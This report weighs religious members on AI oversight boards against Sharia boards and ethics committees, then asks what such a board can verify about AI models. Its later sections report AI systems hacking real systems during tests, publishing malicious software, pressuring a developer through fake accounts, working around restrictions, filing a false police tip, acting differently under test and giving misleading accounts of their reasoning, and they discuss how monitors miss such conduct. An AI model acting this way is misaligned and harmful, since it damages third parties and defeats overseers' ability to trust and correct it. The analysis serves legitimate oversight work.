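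The researchers also interviewed a historian of Catholic social teaching whom they had mistaken for a theologian. She understood the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost all of them she chose no features. She explained that historians try to keep to a text's original meaning, while theologians are used to applying it to new situations. The researchers left her choices out of the results, but her interview is useful for anyone filling a religious seat because it shows that experts on the same teaching can give very different advice if they come from different disciplines.

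The study covered one religious tradition, nearly all the participants lived in the United States, and all four researchers are Christians who know Catholic social teaching well. It also tested product design rather than company oversight. A theologian on a board might be most useful for being willing to vote against managers, and nobody has measured that. Within these limits, the study supports briefing engineers well and giving them access to theologians more than it supports giving theologians a vote.

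### Which religions, and who speaks for them?

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that a company can extract moral principles from religion. He thinks people who see religion as a rule book have scriptural religions in mind, which in practice means Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Training AI on such principles would favour some traditions and distort others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Sam Altman's remark that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" is a good example of what worries Keane.

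Keane was discussing the training of models, and his objection is weaker against a board member, because a Hindu or Buddhist member can explain how people live with a teaching and can protest when colleagues turn it into a rule. But the objection would apply in full to the choice of members. A company that thinks of religion as a set of doctrines with an official spokesman will find it much easier to invite a Catholic cardinal than to find a comparable Sikh, since Sikhism has no single official statement on AI.

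There are also too many traditions for the available seats. If just 15 groups shared one seat in three-year terms, each would hold it once every 45 years. Members might also disagree sharply. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the Covenant's New York roundtable, said that "religious communities see priorities differently". Geshe Lobsang Monlam, a Buddhist monk and scholar, told an Oxford conference that AI "must not act unless it can prove the absence of harm". Some American evangelical leaders have urged President Trump to support the rapid development of useful AI tools while opposing uncontrollable machines, and a board could hardly follow both their advice and Monlam's.

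Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, in *Faith meets code*, accept that religions differ from one another as much as they differ from the secular world, but they call this diversity "not a problem to be resolved but a reality to be surfaced" and warn against imposing a bland uniformity. Their answer suits a consultation, where everyone can speak and nobody has to agree, but it works less well for a board, which must eventually vote. A board would do better to choose members for their judgement and make clear that they do not represent a religion, so that an imam would serve on the same terms as a judge or a doctor.

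That would also help with state neutrality, the principle that a government should not favour one religion over another, or religion over non-religion. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green say that governing AI in a pluralistic society requires care in combining religious and secular approaches. In *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982) the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that let churches veto liquor licences for nearby premises, because it gave them a share of government power. In *McDaniel v. Paty* (1978) the Court had struck down a Tennessee rule barring clergy from serving as delegates to a constitutional convention. A public AI board in the US could therefore probably include a rabbi chosen for her own qualities, but a law that let a church fill a seat would invite a legal challenge. This constraint does not apply to private companies.

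### Technical knowledge and publicity

Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green also acknowledge that religious leaders may lack the necessary technical knowledge. This is a weakness, but many company directors share it, and independent technical staff would help both groups. Sullivan's account suggests that a company can explain its models to religious visitors well enough for a serious discussion. Some candidates also know both religion and technology. One member of the Religious Voices steering committee, for example, works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

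Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers. She told the Associated Press that companies had naively expected to find universal principles of ethics and were now turning to religion to deal with the ambiguity. "At best it's a distraction," she said, and at worst it diverts attention from "things that really matter". Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest, though he thinks some of their staff are sincere.

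Green rejects the charge of ethics washing. He believes Anthropic is sincere, and argues that if it were not, religious thinkers would quickly notice and the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, questions whether it is worth asking what executives really mean, and would rather look at what companies do and what their business models reward. She is right that sincerity is a poor safeguard. DeepMind Health's founders also seem to have been sincere about their reviewers, but the panel still disappeared when the company reorganised.

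Green's point about backlash is stronger if the advisers can speak freely. Four participants in Anthropic's March meeting described it to the Washington Post, so at least some of what happened there became public. A company that wanted only publicity would take a risk by giving a religious member access to test results, a fixed term and the right to publish a dissent. Chowdhury's objection would also be weaker, because a member with those rights, unlike a guest at an occasional dinner with researchers, could demand answers on the subjects she thinks companies are avoiding.

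Véliz also worries that religious language about AI can encourage a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with and give leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". A seat for religious members would not remove this danger. A company could benefit if a religious member's approval made employees or users less willing to question a product. The board could reduce the danger by publishing its reasons in terms that people of any faith or none can assess, and by never presenting a member's vote as a religion's endorsement.

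Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks discussions about making AI ethical take for granted that companies will build it. "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all," Baker said. Advisers who help write a model's constitution are not well placed to ask this, since the company has already decided to build the model. A religious member could usefully ask it only if the board had to approve plans before training began.

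## How have religious members worked on boards in other fields?

Most Islamic banks have a Sharia supervisory board, a group of religious scholars who check that the bank's business follows Islamic law and help decide whether it may sell complicated products. Religious members have a smaller role in medicine and science, where ethics committees and councils often include a chaplain or theologian as one member among many. Both kinds of body have a much longer record than anything faith groups have set up for AI.

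Islamic law forbids interest, gambling and contracts with too much uncertainty, so it affects almost everything a bank sells. Suppose a customer needs a car that costs $20,000. An ordinary bank would lend the money at interest, but an Islamic bank can buy the car and resell it to the customer for $23,000, payable in instalments. The scholars have to check that the bank owns the car, and bears the risk of losing it, before the resale, because otherwise the extra $3,000 is interest.

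### How a bank gets a product approved

Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, set out some of the most detailed rules in *Shariah Governance* (2019). Each bank's scholars form a Sharia committee, and a new product goes through roughly six steps.

1. The bank describes the product, and the committee's secretariat, which includes staff trained in Islamic law, researches the questions it raises. The committee looks at more than the contract. In Bank Muamalat's *Duties and Responsibilities of the Shariah Committee*, its work extends to the product manual, advertisements, sales illustrations and brochures.
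2. The committee decides by simple majority, and the minutes record its reasons and any dissent. The bank must supply all the information the committee needs and pay for outside experts. Anyone who learns that an employee has refused such a request must tell the directors.
3. If the committee can't reach a decision, or the question is new, the bank refers it to a central council of scholars at the central bank.
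4. The directors must give "due regard" to the committee's decision, and they need a procedure for settling disagreements with it. Managers then put the decision into practice.
5. After the launch, compliance staff review the product regularly and internal auditors check it separately. Both groups report to the directors and the committee. If they find a breach, the committee confirms it and endorses a remedy, and the bank must report the breach to the central bank with a plan to correct it.
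6. In the bank's annual report, the committee gives its opinion on whether the bank has complied with Islamic law. At least two members sign it.

"Due regard" is weaker than a veto, since the directors still make the decision. But a bank that overrules its scholars takes a considerable risk. The central bank's definition of Sharia risk includes penalties for ignoring a committee's decisions or advice. Under the law as quoted by Bank Muamalat, anyone who breaks the central bank's Sharia standards can face up to eight years in prison, a fine of up to 25 million ringgit or both. Few ethics boards at technology companies have been backed by comparable penalties. When Axon ignored its board, the members' only remedy was to resign.

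### Who chooses the scholars

The main international standards come from the Bahrain-based Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI). AAOIFI's *GS 1* covers the appointment, composition and reports of Sharia boards. A board needs at least three members who specialise in Islamic commercial law, and none of them may be a director or major shareholder of the bank. The board's rulings bind the bank.

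The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Governance* (2017) requires the same minimum of three members and has shareholders approve them at their annual meeting on the directors' recommendation, so the directors still choose the candidates. An earlier draft of these rules, the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari’a Governance* (2016), also called for an external audit of Sharia compliance, independent of both the scholars and the bank's internal auditors.

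The Express Tribune reported that a later AAOIFI standard requires boards to rotate their members but doesn't limit how long scholars may serve. The standard also calls for boards to include people with expertise in areas such as accounting and law. The newspaper described the boards' work as "largely advisory and reactive", which suggests that binding rulings don't help much if scholars review only what the bank brings them.

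Malaysia has stricter rules. A bank's Shariah committee must have at least five members, or three if the bank has only an Islamic department. All must be Muslims, and most must be qualified in Islamic law. Members cannot serve the same bank for more than nine years, join within two years of being one of its executives, or hold political office. At HSBC Amanah, HSBC's Malaysian Islamic bank, a nomination committee recommends each scholar, the directors approve and the central bank must then agree (*Terms of Reference of Shariah Committee*, 2023). The bank also needs the central bank's written approval to dismiss a scholar, which is stronger protection than members of any frontier AI company's advisory group have.

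### Malaysia's central council

Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance Framework* (2010) describes the country's "two-tier" system, with a committee of scholars in each bank and a Shariah Advisory Council above them all. Without the council, the same contract could be lawful at one bank and forbidden at the next, and a bank might look for scholars who would approve what others had rejected.

The Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's central bank had nine members after a former Federal Court judge joined in February 2026, according to Bernama's *Zabariah Mohd Yusof Appointed Bank Negara Shariah Advisory Council Member* (2026). Its members have expertise in Islamic law, finance, accounting, auditing and ordinary law. Malaysia's king assents to appointments, according to The Star's *Bank Negara appoints Shariah Advisory Council members* (2016). A bank's own Shariah committee can be stricter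 than the council, but the bank must then record the reasons, ask its directors for their views and tell the central bank at once.

The council's rulings can bind judges too. In one case, Kuwait Finance House had financed the lease of ships to JRI Resources, which stopped paying. JRI argued that it had lost income because the bank, as the ships' owner, had failed to carry out major maintenance. The contract made JRI responsible for maintenance, so the case raised the question of whether that clause was valid in Islamic law. Under the statute quoted in Chambers' *Shariah Advisory Council ruling binding on civil courts*, a court must either consider the council's published rulings or refer such a question to the council. If the court refers the question, the council's answer is binding.

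JRI objected that this gave judges' work to a committee of scholars. The Federal Court rejected the objection in April 2019 by five votes to four, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Federal Court of Malaysia affirms constitutionality and binding legal effect of rulings* (2019). The majority reasoned that the council only ascertains what Islamic law is, while the judge applies it to the facts and decides who wins. The council's role can be larger than this suggests, because a ruling on one clause can settle most of a case. But without the council's rulings, judges untrained in Islamic law would have to choose between rival experts, perhaps from different schools of thought.

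### A few scholars hold many of the seats

The greatest weakness of Sharia boards is that they share so many members. Funds@Work's *Shariah Scholars in the GCC*, a survey of scholars in the Gulf, counted about 956 board positions held by 176 people. The top five scholars held 30% of the positions, and Nedham Yacoubi alone held 77. If each of those boards met every two months, as Malaysian Sharia committees must, he would have had 462 meetings a year.

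Bassens, Derudder and Witlox (2011), in *Setting 'Other' Standards*, attribute the concentration of board seats among a few scholars to a shortage of candidates. A scholar needs to know both Islamic law and modern finance, and the industry grew faster than it could train such people. Banks also want scholars whom customers recognise. Each appointment makes a scholar better known, so the next bank is more likely to want the same person.

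Sitting on several boards creates problems besides a lack of time. A religious scholar who sits on the boards of two competing banks learns the plans of both. One who earns fees from many banks may also avoid being difficult with any of them, because the others will hear of it. Virk, Nawaz and Molyneux (2022), in *A canary in a Coalmine!*, suspect that some managers prefer a small group of accommodating scholars, who reassure devout customers while leaving the bank freer to design products.

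Some leading scholars also help write the standards that apply to their own boards. Yacoubi and Mohamed Ali Elgari, who held 64 positions in the Funds@Work count, both belonged to an AAOIFI Sharia body and opposed limits on the number of seats a scholar can hold, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Elgari argued that a limit would not help if it filled boards with unqualified people, and that younger scholars should first learn from older ones as apprentices. His point about training was reasonable, but he also stood to lose many of his own seats. Malaysia limits each scholar to one Islamic bank, one Islamic insurer and one development institution.

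### Do Sharia boards make a difference?

*Shari'ah Supervision, Corporate Governance and Performance* (Mollah and Zaman, 2015) compared 86 Islamic banks with 86 ordinary banks of similar size in 25 countries from 2005 to 2011. It concluded that Sharia boards improve an Islamic bank's performance when they supervise it but have a negligible effect when they only advise. The test was narrower than this conclusion, which limits its value as evidence for giving an oversight board real authority.

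Mollah and Zaman counted the scholars on each board, about four on average, and tested whether banks with more scholars made more money. They did not measure how strictly the boards supervised. They knew the board's role at 75 of the Islamic banks. At the 61 with supervisory boards, each additional scholar was associated with a return on shareholders' equity 1.3 percentage points higher. At the 14 with advisory boards, it was associated with a return 4.0 points lower. The number of scholars had no clear effect on return on assets in either group.

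Fourteen banks is a small group, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Profitable banks may also be able to afford more scholars. The researchers used further statistical methods to account for that possibility, but their main check covered all the Islamic banks together instead of comparing the two kinds of board.

They also sent questionnaires to 71 Sharia board members and received 11 replies. Six respondents described their boards as advisory bodies that merely validated documents, yet eight said that banks treated the boards' rulings as binding, so the line between advising and supervising is evidently unclear in practice. All eleven worked part-time and sat on several boards, and none had known their bank to evaluate the board's performance.

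Later research supports the finding only in part. Virk and colleagues studied 47 Islamic banks in the Gulf from 2007 to 2017. Supervisory boards were associated with better results in most of their tests, but larger boards were not. Twenty prominent scholars held about half of all the seats, and as many as 72% in one year. Banks with a higher proportion of these scholars on their boards did better financially, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They report worse results when one of these scholars also chaired the board, but the difference was statistically significant only for the bank's market value, and only weakly. Another study of the same elite, *The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks*, cites earlier work in which direct links between boards were associated with poorer performance. *A systematic literature review on Sharī'ah governance mechanism and firm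 performance* (2020) examined 21 papers and concluded that more research was needed.

A more basic problem with using any of this work to design an AI board is that profit is a poor measure of whether a Sharia board does its job, which is to keep a bank within religious law. A board that blocked every forbidden product might well leave the bank with lower profits than one that approved everything. The number of products that scholars rejected or changed would be much better evidence, but banks seldom publish it.

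One ruling did have a large visible effect. In November 2007 Taqi Usmani, the president of AAOIFI's Sharia board, declared that most Islamic bonds broke the rules because they imitated ordinary bonds by in effect guaranteeing a return. Bassens and colleagues report that new issues in the first half of 2008 were 40% below the $18.3 billion issued in the same period a year earlier. The credit crisis probably explains some of the fall. The episode reflects badly on the bank-level boards, since scholars had presumably approved the bonds that Usmani condemned.

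### Chaplains and theologians on ethics committees

Research ethics committees review studies on people before the studies begin. In Australia, national guidelines require a committee to have at least eight members: a chair, two members of the community, a lawyer, a health professional, two researchers and a person with a pastoral care role. That person can be a chaplain, a minister of religion or an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander elder, among others. The 1982 guidelines asked for a minister of religion.

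Australia now reserves a seat on its research ethics committees for someone with experience of caring for people in a community, so a committee doesn't have to choose among religions. This person may also notice things that researchers overlook, such as whether a frightened patient will feel free to refuse. The seat carries some power because studies that need the committee's approval can't start without it.

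There is much less evidence on whether pastoral members change decisions. Paul McNeill and colleagues surveyed members of Australian committees in the early 1990s and found that lay members were seen as less influential than medical and scientific members. Pastoral members probably also have less influence on technical questions. Committees usually seek consensus and send studies back for changes more often than they reject them, so even a complete record of decisions would not show who had persuaded whom.

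The German Ethics Council advises parliament and the government on questions in medicine and the life sciences. Parliament and the government each propose half of its 26 members, who serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. The law requires the Council to cover theology, among other fields, and Peter Dabrock, a Protestant theologian, chaired it from 2016 to 2020. Its members have also included Catholic, Jewish and Muslim figures.

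In 2011 the Council considered whether doctors should be allowed to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Thirteen members favoured allowing it in limited cases, and eleven, including the Catholic bishop Anton Losinger, wanted a ban. The Council published both positions, so members of parliament had the strongest arguments for a ban in front of them when they voted to allow testing in limited cases.

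Religious members may have had more influence the following year, after a court in Cologne ruled that circumcising a boy for religious reasons was a criminal assault. The Council was deeply divided on the principle but agreed unanimously that the law should permit the practice under conditions such as informed parents, pain relief and a competent operator. Its Jewish and Muslim members could explain what the practice meant to their communities. Parliament legalised circumcision in December 2012 on broadly similar terms, but without the right to refuse that the Council had wanted for boys old enough to object. Politicians had already promised such a law, so the Council influenced some of the details at most.

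A religious office does not determine how a member will vote. While he was the Anglican bishop of Oxford, Richard Harries sat on the British authority that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. In 2002 he chaired a parliamentary committee that supported embryo research under licence, which the Catholic Church opposed.

### Which lessons apply to AI

An AI oversight board could copy much of Malaysia's procedure, whether or not any of its members were religious. The rules on information would be the most valuable part, especially the duty to report a refused request. The signed annual opinion would also be easy to adopt. OpenAI's safety committee publishes no such opinion, although its members would have a lot to lose by signing a false one.

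Malaysia's division of labour could also work for AI. A central body would settle general questions, a board at each company would apply the answers, and auditors would check the results. Gadinis proposes a similar system for AI, but without a board inside each company that knows the business. The system would also need an equivalent of the central bank's control over dismissals, a power that no AI regulator in the United States currently has.

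The scholars' authority over the content of a decision would be much harder to transfer to an AI board. They apply a body of law that banks, customers and courts in their countries accept as the right standard. Malaysian scholars have allowed some sales of debt that Gulf scholars reject, but the scholars argue from shared texts with methods they all recognise. No religious or secular code has that standing for AI. A rabbi and an imam on a safety board might both consider human life sacred but share no rule for how much help with virology a model should give.

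Sharia boards can also read what they are approving, because a contract contains the terms that will govern the product. An AI board depends on tests, since it can learn little about what a model will do by reading the numbers inside it. Even with readable contracts, scholars have approved products that follow the form of Islamic law but work much like interest-bearing loans, a common criticism that Bassens and colleagues repeat. An AI company could similarly satisfy every clause of its safety framework with a model that the people who wrote the framework would have considered dangerous.

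Mistakes are also easier to correct in banking than in AI. A bank that has earned forbidden income can give it to charity and rewrite the contract, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Islamic banks have customers who chose them for religious reasons and may leave if the scholars object, whereas most chatbot users have never asked whether a board approved the product.

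The shortage of scholars is the most directly relevant warning for AI companies. Very few people know both a religious tradition and frontier AI well, and companies looking for religious members would probably approach the same well-known people. In the Gulf, two scholars who each held dozens of board seats opposed any limit on how many one person could hold. AI companies could adopt a limit like Malaysia's now, before anyone holds enough seats to have a reason to oppose it.

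## What can a board verify about an AI system?

An AI oversight board must judge a model by what it did on particular occasions, because the board cannot read a model the way a Sharia board reads a contract. This evidence can establish that a company ran a test, that it released the model it tested, and that a model can do something dangerous. It gives much weaker support to the claims that a model cannot do something dangerous and that it will behave well when millions of people use it, which are the claims that matter most before a release.

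### Five claims, from easiest to hardest to check

The easiest claim to check is that the company ran a test. A dated log can confirm this if it records the model version, the settings and a full transcript of every attempt. A lay member can count the transcripts, compare the total with the managers' summary and ask about any difference. This clerical work catches real errors. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report that May and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, which a lay member would have been less likely to notice. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model automating research was very low, but only because other evidence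 had appeared since.

Logs can also show whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. To discover this, someone only had to think of checking the contractors' system separately from the customers'.

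A board will find it somewhat harder to confirm that the released model is the one the company tested. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the billions of numbers in a model's weights, and changing any of those numbers changes the code. A lay member can compare the hashes in the test report and the release record, though an engineer must confirm that both are genuine. But the same weights can behave differently with new instructions, tools or filters. Anthropic, for example, runs its hacking tests without the safeguards that protect its released models. That is sensible for finding out what a model could do, but the results describe a different system from the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside checks on AI companies, would have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions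 change.

A single success is enough to show that a model can do a dangerous task. The evidence is a transcript and, preferably, a repeat in front of a witness. A lay board member can follow a demonstration but will need a specialist to explain how dangerous the task is. For example, repeating a textbook's account of a virus is much less worrying than solving the laboratory problem on which most attempts fail.

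Repeated failures cannot fully establish that a model is unable to do a task. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Brief extra training might bring out an ability that ordinary questions did not reveal, or the model might perform below its true ability on purpose. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but it did not find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. This expert judgement is reasonable, but a lay board member can only ask how the experts reached it and cannot check it.

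The hardest claim for a board to verify is that a model will behave well in use, because it covers a huge variety of future situations, including some in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Enough tests can establish an upper limit on how often the model fails under test conditions, but repeating the same test does not show whether those conditions resemble actual use.

### What 300 clean runs show

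Suppose a company tests its model 300 times to see whether it will delete a customer's files without permission, and it never does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one run has no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 independent runs have none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, this is about 4.9%.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Chance that all 300 runs are clean |
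|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%. The rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 deleted file collections in a million uses. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass the test about three times out of four.

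Anyone can estimate the highest failure rate consistent with a test by dividing three by the number of clean runs, meaning runs without a failure. After 3,000 clean runs, that rate is about 0.1%. To rule out more than one failure in a million uses, the company would need about three million clean runs. With 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, but a single failure in those 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

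The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe. Members may have other reasons to think the true rate is far lower, such as the record of earlier models, but the test alone does not show that it is.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A company might reach 300 runs by writing 30 scenarios and running each one ten times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the company has made only 30 observations, and the highest failure rate compatible with the result is about 9.5%.

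Repeated testing can also mislead a board. Suppose engineers make a small change after each failed series of 300 runs and test again, but none of the changes has any effect. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the first 20 series will finish without a failure. A board that sees only that series will think the engineers have fixed the problem.

### How test conditions can mislead

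Even a large number of tests may reveal little, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

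Anthropic gave a fuller account in September. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which spanned six test runs. That is one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. But when Anthropic later simulated Mythos 5's situation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The failure was rare overall but very common in one situation, an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic had never tested that combination, and its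 checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Ten runs of a test with that combination would have been more informative than thousands of runs of the other tests.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

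Anthropic met this problem when it ran the same simulation on two newer models. They took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real one. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar case, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models did better but disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Lay board members can't settle that dispute, but they can refuse to treat the improved results as proof until specialists do.

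Asking the model what it was thinking doesn't help much either. In July Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that Claude apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. It based this on what the model had written in its reasoning. The company withdrew the explanation in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incident and varied the evidence that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack even as that evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. A board member who reads a transcript should therefore give more weight to what the model did than to the reasons it gave, however sensible they sound.

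### What each level of access adds

How much outside testers can learn depends on what the company lets them see. With black-box access, the lowest level, they can give the model questions or tasks and observe the results. Most outside audits worked this way in 2024, when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues) argued that it was not enough. Testers find only the failures they think to look for, and they can't easily tell whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. When the model fails, its answer alone often doesn't explain why.

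*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system under review, and testers can repeat their questions as often as they like without knowing how the system works. The paper also described the results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which now looks too optimistic because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

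Access to the model's inner workings, known as white-box access, allows stronger tests. Testers who have the weights can calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a dangerous answer, instead of guessing. They can retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. They can also examine the patterns of activity inside the model while it works. Anthropic did this after the hacking incidents and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. These methods can give a board reason to suspect a model's statements, but the board should not expect them to detect lies reliably.

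Casper and colleagues called access to a company's records "outside-the-box" access. These records cover how the company trained the model, what data it used, how it runs the model and what its own tests found. They are often the most useful kind of access for an oversight board because they show what the company knew and when. Lay members can also contribute most when reviewing records. A former judge, for example, may be better than an engineer at noticing that a memo contradicts a later presentation.

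METR's work at Anthropic shows how this access has grown. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts of the company's report with and without the confidential passages, got written answers and interviewed staff. In a March 2026 review of another report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. According to its summary of that review, METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

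*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts such checks into four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which the proposal describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole, including its security and safety decision-making. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

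This scale gives lay members a simple way to interpret a favourable audit. At level 1, the auditors may be right that everything they saw was in order, but they cannot rule out that the company showed them the wrong things.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A board that reads only the conclusion of an outside review can miss its most important finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models were probably not hiding any strong abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm on average, and that unnoticed misalignment that was both severe and general was very unlikely. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to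 stop much of any remaining harm.

Three METR researchers checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small wording changes after hearing the company's comments.

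METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Examples in the internal version also led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

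A manager could truthfully tell the directors that METR agreed with the company, and the directors would miss that the agreement depended on limits in the models' abilities. Those limits will not last, because the company is working to remove them. Another concern is that METR's tests in June had failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, although METR had other grounds for its judgement.

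In November METR published two more documents, based on much deeper access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

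Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt the company expressed in the confidential version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

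Directors, unlike the public, can ask for the private version of the risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of the report, but it has not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Incidents that took months to find

A risk report can include only what the company has noticed. On 9 October 2026, eleven days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

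In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A risk report published in mid-August may well have come too early to mention the incident.

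One of the hacking incidents, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, went unnoticed for much longer than the others. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search so that it could disclose the other incidents quickly, but that search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

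Nobody could read that many transcripts, so companies have little choice but to use models to check models. However, the checking model can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

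In February, even directors with the power to halt Anthropic's hacking tests would have had no reason to do so, because nobody in the company had yet noticed what had happened in January.

### How information reaches a board

Directors usually hear about an incident at the end of a long chain. A computer records what the model did, a monitor flags it, an engineer decides it matters, a manager decides the board should know, and somebody reduces it to a paragraph. Each step can lose the information or change its meaning. The January incident was lost at the start, before any manager could have concealed it.

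Managers' reports are the fastest and best-informed source, but they come from the people whose work the board is judging. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how much such reports can leave out. Deliberate concealment is probably less common than the loss of caveats. An engineer's "we think so, but the test was short" can become "testing found no problem" after two rounds of editing, without anyone lying.

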